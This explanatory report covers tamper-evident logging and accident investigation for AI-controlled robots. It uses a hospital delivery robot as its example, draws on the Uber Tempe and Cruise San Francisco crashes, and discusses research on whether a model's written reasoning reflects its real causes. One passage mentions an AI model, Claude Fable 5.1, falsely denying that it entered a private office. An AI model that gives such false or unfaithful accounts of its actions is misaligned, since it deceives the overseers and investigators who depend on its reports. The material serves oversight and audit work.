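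Compression keeps more images in the same space. Lossless compression preserves every detail but often saves little. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports that in ground tests for a spacecraft experiment, compressing a 5-gigabyte ROS 2 bag to about 4 gigabytes delayed the end of the recording by around ten minutes. The paper also warns that the bag's database could be left in a state that makes data hard to recover. The team decided to record without compression and compress the files later. The MCAP file format can compress data in small chunks during recording. Users can recover a partly written file after an interruption, though messages waiting for the next chunk may be lost.

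Lossy compression, as in JPEG images and ordinary video, saves far more space than lossless compression by discarding detail that people rarely notice. On a hospital floor, that detail might include a thin drip line. The draft standard stores images as hexadecimal text, which takes two characters for every byte and so cancels some of the saving.

A ring buffer keeps only the newest data by overwriting the oldest. Rosbag2's "snapshot mode" keeps recent messages in memory and writes them to disk only on request. Thirty seconds from the example camera would take up about 830 megabytes, and according to ROS 2's documentation, memory use can reach twice the chosen limit. Data in memory is also lost if the power fails, which may happen in the accident being investigated. A ring buffer on disk avoids this loss. An April 2026 ROS release added an option to limit the number of bag files, so an operator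 can keep, for example, the latest twelve five-minute files.

Software has to decide when to save a snapshot. Suitable triggers for the delivery robot include hard braking, contact, a guard's refusal and a press of the emergency stop. Triggers can miss events that the robot doesn't detect. If it brushes a patient's leg without registering the contact, it won't save a snapshot, and the buffer may have overwritten the evidence by the time the patient complains. A small continuous log alongside the snapshots would at least preserve the robot's position and speed.

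Snapshots can also omit information that the robot published long before the event. If a robot publishes its map only once, at startup, a snapshot of the last 30 seconds would show its movements without the map. Rosbag2 can store the latest message on chosen topics and repeat it at the start of each file. The hospital would need to do the same for the rule version.

A recorder can also capture a message that the planner never received. *ros2probe* (2026), which presents a monitoring tool for ROS 2, reports a test that deliberately dropped 10 per cent of the data on a network link. The receiving component lost 9.2 per cent of its messages and the recorder, rosbag2, lost 11.1 per cent, but they lost mostly different messages because each received its own copy. Rosbag2 missed only 9 per cent of the messages that the component had missed, about what chance would produce.

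This is a serious weakness for accident investigations. If the message "person ahead" got lost on its way to the planner, the bag would probably still contain it, and the planner would appear to have received the warning and failed to respond. The ros2probe team's own recorder, which reads the same network traffic as the receiving component, identified every loss. Each decision record could also list the messages the planner used. Losses on this scale may be uncommon, because many ROS 2 messages travel within one computer rather than over an unreliable network.

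MCAP files have an optional counter for each message, which can reveal gaps. They also have separate fields for when a component sent a message and when the recorder received it, so an investigator can measure the delay. If the sending time is unavailable, the recorder must enter the receiving time in both fields, so the delay can't be measured from them.

### What a planner's reasoning is worth

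Many AI planners and some VLAs write out their reasoning before acting. This "chain of thought" is the easiest part of a record to read, but it may not provide the reasons that level 4 of IEEE 7001 requires, because a model can write a sensible reason for an action that had another cause.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. When people evaluated a leading driving model, the quality of its reasoning was not consistently linked to improvements in the path it chose. On an artificial set of rare situations, a model trained further for faithfulness was 1.6 times as responsive to changes as a leading model.

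A simpler problem is a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions, which *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". For example, the delivery robot might write "wait" and keep rolling. A decision record exposes this mismatch because it holds both the text and the measured movement, but it can't expose a hidden cause in the same way.

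Researchers can test for hidden causes by changing the reasoning and observing whether the action changes too. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this on simulated tasks with DeepThinkVLA, a model that reasons in plain text. A corrupted instruction made the model fail more often. Keeping that instruction but replacing the model's reasoning with the text it had written for the correct one recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, so the text did influence the robot's movements.

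However, the influence varied by task, and corrupted reasoning did the most damage where words alone determined the goal. If the delivery robot's model behaved similarly, its reasoning might be good evidence of why it chose ward 4 but weaker evidence of why it steered left around a bed in plain view of the camera.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures the same influence by cutting the reasoning short. The researchers had a model act after zero reasoning steps, then one, then two, and so on. If stopping early barely changes the action, the remaining steps had little effect on it. A version that reasons while the robot continues to act generally scored lower, probably because its text lags behind events. A robot that must keep acting while it reasons is likely to have the same problem.

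These experiments show that reasoning text can be one cause of an action, but not that it lists every cause. For example, "person in path" could have contributed to the stop even if the planner also mistook a shadow for a step. An investigator can reasonably treat the text as a lead to check against the images, the command and the movement, but should be wary of using it alone to blame or clear anyone.

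The text is useful only if it dates from before the action. The robot should save it word for word, with the time, and label it as the model's output. An explanation that a person requests afterwards is weaker evidence, as Claude Fable 5.1's false denials about entering a private office showed. Level 3 of IEEE 7001 for users specifies this kind of explanation, through a "why did you just do that?" function. Winfield, Booth and colleagues note that an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and may introduce errors, and that explanations can make people overconfident in a model.

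### When the controller writes nothing

Many learned controllers produce no text, so there is no stated reason for their actions to record. They may also issue dozens of commands a second, too many to treat each one as a decision. The hospital could log an entry whenever the instruction changes, the guard intervenes or the robot's speed changes sharply, and take regular samples in between.

For each entry, the recorder can save the controller's inputs, output and exact version. If the controller keeps a memory of earlier observations or makes random choices, the recorder must also save the contents of that memory and the random seed. If rerunning the controller on the same inputs produces the same command, an investigator can then change one thing at a time to see what affects the command. For example, if a robot stopped with a person in view, the investigator can remove the person from the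 image and run the controller again. If it still produces a stop command, the robot probably didn't stop because of the person.

This kind of test treats the controller much as *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* treats reasoning text, and it doesn't rely on the model's explanations of its own behavior. However, the replay must use the exact inputs. If the robot compressed an image after the controller used it, a replay from the compressed copy starts with a slightly different picture and may give a different command. The recorder therefore needs to keep the original images for a few seconds around each event, which it can do with a ring buffer.

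Replay also requires the old model. Robot controllers now go out of date within months, and a supplier that runs its model on a remote server may switch it off. The hospital's contract would have to require the supplier to keep a working copy of every version that had controlled one of the hospital's robots, for as long as an injured person could still bring a claim.

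## How can an auditor tell that a record is complete and unaltered?

Suppose the delivery robot knocks someone over after its guard allowed it to keep moving. If somebody edited the log to show that the guard had ordered a stop, the blame would shift from the guard to the brakes. Cryptography can expose such an edit, but it is much less help if the robot never recorded the guard's decision. An auditor therefore has to check for missing events as well as altered ones.

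### Linking entries with hashes

A hash can serve as a fingerprint of a log entry or a version of the robot's rules, because any edit to either changes its hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is one word or an hour of video, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash stored beside each entry would not stop a forger, who could edit the entry and calculate a new hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each calculation:

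hash of entry i = H(i, text of entry i, hash of entry i − 1)

Here is a chain of four entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person detected 3.0 m ahead | None | a41c |
| 2 | Guard allowed 0.8 m/s | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | Contact with person | 7be0 | 19d5 |
| 4 | Robot stopped | 19d5 | c362 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Guard ordered a stop", its hash becomes, say, 5f08. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be0, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes finds a mismatch. The forger can put 5f08 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards, and the chain then ends in a different value, such as e97a instead of c362.

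In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) tested a hash-chained log on data from 103 simulated runs of the Unitree G1 humanoid. Li made four copies of each log and put a different fault in each: one record altered, one deleted from the middle, two neighbouring records swapped, or one duplicated. The software detected all 412 faults, and chaining made the logs only 1.72 per cent larger. Li's check of plain logs could not have found any of these faults, because it tested only whether software could read each line.

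Li's prototype took about 18 milliseconds to add each record, because it rechecked the whole chain every time. Adding 500 records took 52 seconds. A recorder that stores the latest hash can avoid this delay. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a recording tool for AI-assisted office work, reports about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. Chaining events takes 93 times as long as adding them to a plain list, but it is still fast enough for a robot that saves its joint readings 500 times a second.

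### What a chain alone misses

If someone deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain, but the log no longer shows the collision. Li's tests didn't cover this case. To detect the deletion, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the final hash or the expected number of records. The auditor also needs outside evidence to detect a complete rewrite, since a forger can recalculate every hash and produce a log with no mismatches.

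Digital signatures make it harder to alter a log without detection. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the private key is in an ordinary file on the robot, whoever can edit the log can probably use the key too. A secure chip can instead keep the key inside and return only signatures, so someone who removes the robot's storage drive and edits the log on a laptop can't sign the new version.

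The chip gives less protection against someone who controls the recorder's software, because they can send the chip forged entries to sign. Signatures also don't reveal that the last entries are missing, since the remaining ones are still genuine. The recorder can change its signing key after each entry and erase the old one, so that someone who breaks in at noon can't forge the morning's entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces methods with changing keys to 1999 and notes that they require careful key management.

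Regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, called anchoring, protects better against both problems. The hospital's insurer could receive a hash every minute and store it with the time. If it received c362 just after the collision, a log that ends in e97a or stops at entry 2 can't be the original. The insurer never sees the log, and a day's hashes take up only 46 kilobytes.

Anchoring protects only the entries made before the robot sent its latest hash. With one hash a minute, a forger could rewrite up to a minute of events, possibly including the collision. The robot should send an extra hash immediately after hard braking or contact. It can't do this in the lift, where it has no signal, so entries made there can be altered until it reconnects and sends a hash.

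### Proving one entry among a million

A Merkle tree lets an injured person's lawyer verify the guard's decision without seeing records about other patients. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until only one hash remains. The hospital anchors this last hash, called the root.

In a log with four entries, the bottom row contains their hashes, A, B, C and D. The next row contains AB, calculated from A and B, and CD, calculated from C and D. The root is calculated from AB and CD. To prove that entry 2 was in the log, the hospital gives the lawyer the entry and the hashes A and CD. The lawyer hashes the entry to get B, combines A and B to get AB, combines AB and CD to get the root, and compares the root with the insurer's copy.

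Proving that an entry is in a log of four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the hospital therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a chain of entry hashes, proving an early entry against the final hash could take nearly a million hashes, or about 32 megabytes. The hospital should also add a random number to each entry, because otherwise the lawyer could guess the text of a short neighbouring entry and test the guess against its hash.

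However, adding an entry to a tree-based log takes the recorder longer as the log grows, while adding one to a chain always takes the same time, as White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) point out in *Black Block Recorder*. They chose chains because a robot usually has less computing power than its auditors. The hospital could use both if the robot kept a chain and a server built a tree from it every hour.

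### What an untouched log can leave out

A valid chain and a correct root show that the log still contains what the recorder wrote, but not that the recorder wrote down everything. A technician could switch off the recorder before a risky test, or send the motors a command that bypasses it.

The main protection is to make every command pass through the component that records it. Tallam applies a similar principle, "complete mediation", to AI agents by requiring a check at every step. In the delivery robot, the guard already sits between the planner and the motors, so it is a good place to record commands. The motor controllers could also reject any command without the recorder's signature, which would prevent anyone from using the maintenance port to bypass the recorder.

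Messages between other parts of the robot can go missing too, and the suppliers of those parts may have reasons to hide them. Suppose one company makes the delivery robot's person detector and another makes its planner. After a collision, the planner's supplier would benefit if the log showed that no warning had arrived. *ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes a system in which the sender attaches a signed hash to each message and the receiver returns its own signed hash. Each then logs the exchange with both signatures, so the planner's supplier can't deny receiving a warning that its software signed for.

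Yoon and Shao prove that this method exposes false or hidden entries as long as the sender and receiver don't collude. If the same company made both, it could program them to leave out the same message, and an auditor would find no trace of it. The method can also make the robot less safe, because a sender withholds its next message if the receiver fails to acknowledge the last one. A fault in the planner's acknowledgements could therefore cut it off from later warnings about people.

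### Gaps, heartbeats and lost power

Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries if the planner numbers its commands before sending them. Numbers that the recorder assigns add little to a hash chain, because an event that never reached the recorder has no number. The motor controllers can also count the commands they carry out. If they carried out 9,412 commands and the log contains 9,400, 12 commands bypassed the recorder or got lost on the way to it.

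A heartbeat is a short entry that the recorder makes at regular intervals, even when nothing is happening. Without heartbeats, an auditor can't distinguish a quiet hour from one when the recorder was off. If the robot also sends heartbeats to the insurer, they help the auditor detect when the end of a log is missing. For example, if the insurer has heartbeat 900 and the hospital's log stops at 880, the log is missing at least 20 heartbeats.

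A power failure can cut off an entry. Li's prototype has no procedure for recovering from this. White and colleagues warn that with some changing-key methods, a sudden power loss could leave the recorder unable to continue its log. Their recorder resumes from its last known hash. When the power returns, a recorder should add an entry with the times the gap began and ended, but it can't recover the missing data. A small backup battery could keep the recorder running through the last moments of an accident.

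Systems differ in whether they keep operating when recording fails. Tallam's architecture for office software prevents unrecorded work by blocking an action unless every required check succeeds. Yoon and Shao's model car keeps driving if the log server fails. For a vehicle in traffic, a sudden stop could be more dangerous than a gap in the log.

The hospital could choose a response for each kind of failure. If the robot always stopped when its recorder failed, a vandal could easily use it to block a corridor, but if it never stopped, anyone could work unobserved by unplugging the recorder. If the robot loses its connection to the insurer, it can continue and send the missing hashes later. If the recorder fails, the robot can finish its delivery at low speed, park clear of doors and refuse new work until someone has repaired the recorder. If the same fault has disabled the guard, the robot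 should go to a safe state immediately.

### What makes an AI system auditable

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They wrote about software agents, but the conditions also apply to the delivery robot:

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the robot's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
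| Action recoverability | What happened? | It contains a command to drive but not the speed |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that the guard refused |
| Policy checkability | Can I decide whether the robot complied? | It has no field for a nurse's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It identifies the controller but not who requested the task |
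| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | The hospital can edit it without trace |

The paper's point about missing fields matters most for operators. If a rule requires a nurse's approval before the robot enters the isolation room, and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't determine whether the robot complied, even if every entry is correctly signed. Whenever the hospital adds a rule, it should therefore check that the log contains the information needed to verify compliance.

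Nian and colleagues also rank protection against alteration. Level 0 has none. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes protect their contents. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can check. Someone could still cut off the end of a level 3 log, so the hospital would also need anchoring.

The paper groups the methods for meeting the five conditions into "detect", "enforce" and "recover". Before deployment, engineers can detect problems, such as actions the code doesn't log, by scanning the code. During operation, a guard can enforce rules and record each decision. After an incident, investigators can recover some information from surviving evidence. Nian and colleagues recommend using all three because scanning code doesn't reveal what the system will do, and investigators can't recreate evidence that nobody captured.

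A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44 per cent of them critical. These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability, because the scanner checked for security weaknesses rather than missing records.

The evidence for enforcement is more direct. A guard that checked software agents' requests and kept signed, chained records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless requests. A robot's planner could tolerate this delay before a step such as "drive to ward 4", but a controller that sends 500 commands a second has only 2 milliseconds for each, so it would need a faster check.

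To recover authorship without logs, the researchers hid a statistical pattern in the text that each AI agent writes. The pattern identified which agent had written each piece of text with 82 to 87 per cent accuracy. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, accuracy was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. This method might help to show which model wrote a plan, but it couldn't show which learned controller moved an arm.

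### A draft format for audit trails

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common logging format for AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists it as an individual submission with no assigned publication stream, and no working group has adopted it. The "Standards Track" label in its heading shows the status the author intends for it. The August 2026 revision expires on 19 February 2027.

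Each record in Sharif's format contains the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. The August revision added a field showing whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Sharif argues that a refusal logged afterwards doesn't prove that the guard prevented anything, so the recorder must log refusals first. For high-risk systems, it must also log permission before any action that changes something outside the agent, then log the result separately.

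The delivery robot could follow this by logging the guard's permission to enter ward 4 before it moves and its arrival afterwards. For rapid motor commands, it could use the draft's option to log during a continuous action. A dishonest recorder could still backdate a late entry. A timestamp from an independent service would show that the entry existed by a certain time, and the draft recommends such timestamps for systems with higher levels of trust.

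The draft also recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key for such systems. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the platform that runs the log signs every entry so that an agent can't forge its own history. Sharif's format ends each session with a count of its entries to help auditors notice missing records. If a session has no closing entry, monitoring software should flag it as "orphaned" and add one.

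Robots would need additions to the format, which protects privacy by storing hashes of an action's inputs and outputs rather than the originals. An investigator would find a hash of the robot's commanded speed, for example, and would have to get the speed itself from a separate store. If the hospital had deleted that store, the audit trail could show that a command existed but not what speed it specified.

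Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for an IETF meeting to form a working group on the broader problem of linking agents' audit records across organisations. The request was declined on 6 July 2026, according to its history page. For now, an operator that adopted Sharif's format would be relying on a proposal that could still change or expire.

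### Outside notary or blockchain?

The hashes can go to a single outside organisation or to a blockchain. *Black Block Recorder* uses a blockchain whose computers belong to approved members. Its recorder runs in a protected area of the robot's processor and saves the full log to ordinary storage. It publishes only hashes, which both the robot and the recorder must sign, so a forger would need both keys to add a false entry. Each chain starts from a random number, because logs with similar openings would otherwise produce recognisable hashes.

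In *Accountability of Things* (2023), smart devices send their hashes to an outside "log notary" instead. *AuthROS* (2022) connects robots to Ethereum. The table compares the reported costs of these systems and ADLP, though the tests measured different things:

| System | Who holds the log or its hashes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and Shao | A trusted log server | On a one-tenth-scale self-driving car, processor use rose from 83.2% with ordinary logging to 88.7%, and the log grew by 1.1%; hashing and signing took about 3 ms |
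| *Accountability of Things* | An outside notary | Two extra hash calculations per entry; the device sends one hash per entry and one per batch |
| White and colleagues | A blockchain with approved members | About 110 kilobits a second for a small robot with 20 data channels, by calculation |
| *AuthROS* | Ethereum | 6.34 ms to calculate a digest of 800 kilobytes of encrypted data |

White and colleagues' figure is about 1 per cent of the 1.4 megabytes a second the robot writes to its own disk. In benchmarks, their recorder lost about as many messages as the standard ROS 2 recorder until the processor became overloaded. Most of the network traffic is signatures and other packaging, since each published hash and its number take up only 36 bytes. The AuthROS figure excludes the time Ethereum takes to accept an entry. The ADLP prototype used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are now too short to protect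 evidence that may have to last for years.

Blockchains also add delay. *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2022) explains that an entry is confirmed only when it appears in a block, so storage time depends partly on the wait for new blocks. *Event-driven Fabric Blockchain -- ROS 2 Interface* (2023) sends drones' position data and control commands through a blockchain, and increases the demands on the controllers to find when the delay makes control ineffective. An audit log doesn't require sending commands through a blockchain, because the robot can write an entry locally, act, and publish the hash later.

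A notary can give the hospital most of the same protection with less equipment. It could return a signed, dated receipt for each hash, which the hospital would keep with the log. However, a notary could go out of business or help the hospital replace a log. The hospital should therefore send the hashes to two unrelated organisations, such as its insurer and its regulator, so that a forger would need help from both.

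A blockchain may still suit competing companies that can't agree on who should keep the record, but its value depends largely on who runs its computers. White and colleagues warn that trust can falter if there are too few computers or one party dominates. If the robot's maker controlled most of them, the hospital would be better off using its insurer's server.

### Accurate records of false readings

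Even a complete, unaltered and properly anchored log can be inaccurate. If the delivery robot's scanner overstates every distance, the recorder will hash and sign the false readings and send the hashes to the insurer as usual. Every later check will succeed, because the checks test only whether a reading has changed since the robot recorded it.

Signing the reading inside the scanner would stop other software from altering it on the way to the recorder. The signed reading could still be misleading if the scanner was badly calibrated, its lens was dirty or someone had put a cardboard figure in the corridor. To find such errors, an investigator has to compare the reading with independent evidence, such as the robot's camera images or the hospital's security video, and test the scanner against a measured distance.

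## What have investigations learned from robots' records?

Two detailed investigations of self-driving car accidents show how much a robot's records can explain. In Tempe, Arizona, the car's data covered almost every moment before a woman's death, but didn't explain why the company had relied on one employee, who was distracted, to prevent it. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi recorded an entire accident, but the company that ran it failed to tell federal and state regulators about the worst part.

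### The last seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame, obtained data and video from the car's 39 minutes on public roads. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

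| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Predicted that she would move along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between those two predictions |
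| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Predicted that she would move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
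| 0.02 | 63 km/h | No new classification | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for it to record several positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane as a car or bicycle normally would. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

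The car braked so late because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. The car travelled almost 19 metres in that second. The software could then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. By then, even that could not prevent it, so the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

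Even without the one-second wait, the car could not have reached full braking before impact. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It could increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Uber later removed the wait and quadrupled the rate at which braking could increase.

The car slowed slightly before the software recognised the emergency because it was preparing for a right turn on its planned route. The software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before the impact. With a log of speed alone, investigators could have mistaken this slowing for an early reaction to the woman, but they also had a record of the plan. However, a communication delay left them unsure whether the final slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

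The Volvo's own control modules also saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data from just before and after the impact. NTSB investigators found that these data matched Uber's records of the car's movement, but the comparison couldn't confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman.

### Causes outside the car's data

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. A camera facing the driver's seat recorded her looking down 23 times in the final three minutes, but the phone was out of view. Police obtained records from video-streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her.

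Investigators learned from interviews and company documents why nobody had noticed this habit. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the driver-facing cameras, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber couldn't say how often it made such checks, because it recorded only the ones that found a violation.

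Uber also had no safety division. Its head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it during self-driving tests because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

In interviews, operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The car's data could show that the software handled such a pedestrian badly, but not that Uber already knew to expect one. Among the contributing causes, the NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs.

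### The wrong kind of collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove forward about 6 metres with her trapped underneath.

Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators and the media. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent found that the taxi's software had correctly identified both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. The software then lost track of her as she tumbled over the Nissan, and last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact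 because the software detected an obstacle, and was still travelling at 30 km/h when it hit her.

The software determined the point of impact from the woman's last tracked position. The laser scanners it relied on could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the taxi was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. Although the taxi was already in that lane, a mistake in its map caused the software to reject its position as a place to stop.

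The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, started moving again less than a tenth of a second later, and reached 12 km/h. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped again only because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction.

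If the taxi had kept only a summary of its decisions, an investigator might have concluded that it had a minor side collision and sensibly pulled over. Other data revealed the mistake. The cameras showed the woman in front of the taxi, the anti-lock brakes activated when a front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated later as her body resisted being dragged. The hospital's delivery robot could make a similar error about a patient's position, so its recorder should preserve images, wheel speeds and brake signals as well as the software's conclusions.

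### Having the video and disclosing it

Cruise had evidence of the dragging within hours. Cruise's filing gives the following sequence for the day after the accident:

| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The complete 45-second video, with nine camera views, became available, but Cruise's system notified nobody |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer told colleagues that the taxi had probably moved with the woman underneath |
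| 6:28 a.m. | Staff received a link to the complete video |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), again without mentioning it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise filed a written report with NHTSA that omitted the dragging |

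More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before these briefings. Cruise's team planned to play the complete video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody described what the officials had missed. Cruise employees said they did discuss the dragging that day with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, which had seen the video without interruption.

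Cruise was also trying to correct news stories that blamed its taxi for the Nissan's initial collision. Its staff told reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. They kept saying so into the afternoon, by which time senior members of the communications team knew that it had moved again. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, after a city politician described it to a reporter.

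Cruise told NHTSA in its second written report, on 10 October, that it had nothing to update. A paralegal had asked colleagues for news, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition, and filed the report without a lawyer's review. Cruise finally described the dragging in its third report, after consulting General Motors.

The DMV and Cruise still disagree about the first briefing. DMV officials said the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said Cruise had played the complete version, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer confirmed that it held the complete video and that the presenter had shared the screen for more than 20 minutes, but couldn't establish which version was played or whether it ran to the end. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the complete version, but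 that connection problems might have kept the officials from seeing the dragging.

When the DMV asked for more footage, Cruise prepared a longer video but left out the camera views that showed the impact and later movement most clearly. DMV officials noticed that the nine-camera version was missing, and Cruise uploaded it on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

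Hash chains and signatures would not have prevented this dispute, because nobody had altered the taxi's original video. The taxi had timed the accident to hundredths of a second, but the account of what officials saw depended on people's memories. If the delivery robot hurt someone, the hospital could avoid the same problem by sending investigators every camera view before a meeting, with a hash of each file and a written description of every movement after contact. It could also log who received which version and when.

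Investigators may also need to know who inside a company saw the evidence. A contractor at the San Francisco scene photographed a trail of blood along the taxi's path, and staff uploaded the pictures to Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The database could show which employees had opened it but not which photographs they had viewed. This made it harder for Quinn Emanuel to establish what each person knew before the briefings.

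Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had deliberately misled regulators. Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it didn't interview the regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This admission is stronger evidence about the written report than Quinn Emanuel's finding, though it doesn't settle which video the DMV saw.

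Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a case while the company meets certain conditions. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the agreement lasts three years. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. After the accident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

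Cruise later published Exponent's analysis with confidential business information blacked out, including parts of the description of how the taxi detected collisions. Outsiders therefore can't fully check Exponent's conclusion that the software misjudged the impact.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

In February 2024, Winfield and colleagues staged a robot accident to test how well investigators could use an ethical black box recorder. The robot was a powered exoskeleton, which a person wears to help move their arms. Six people played the wearer, a co-worker, a supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative. Only the wearer knew the whole story in advance, so that the other witnesses would see events for the first time.

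Two investigators, also volunteers, arrived after the performance knowing only the type of robot involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six participants and then read the recorder's data. They soon realised that there had been two accidents.

In the story, Paul was wearing the exoskeleton to lift boxes in a warehouse when he got into a scuffle with his co-worker, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denied. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which supported Paul's account. However, the missing muscle-sensor readings left this finding in doubt. The recorder also took only one set of readings a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

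Paul then ignored his manager's advice to take a break and resumed work without waiting for a supervisor. A box fell on his face, and a colleague found him unconscious. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager suspected that Paul was upset after the scuffle and had made a wrong movement. All the recorder's readings had dropped to zero at the time of the accident, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power.

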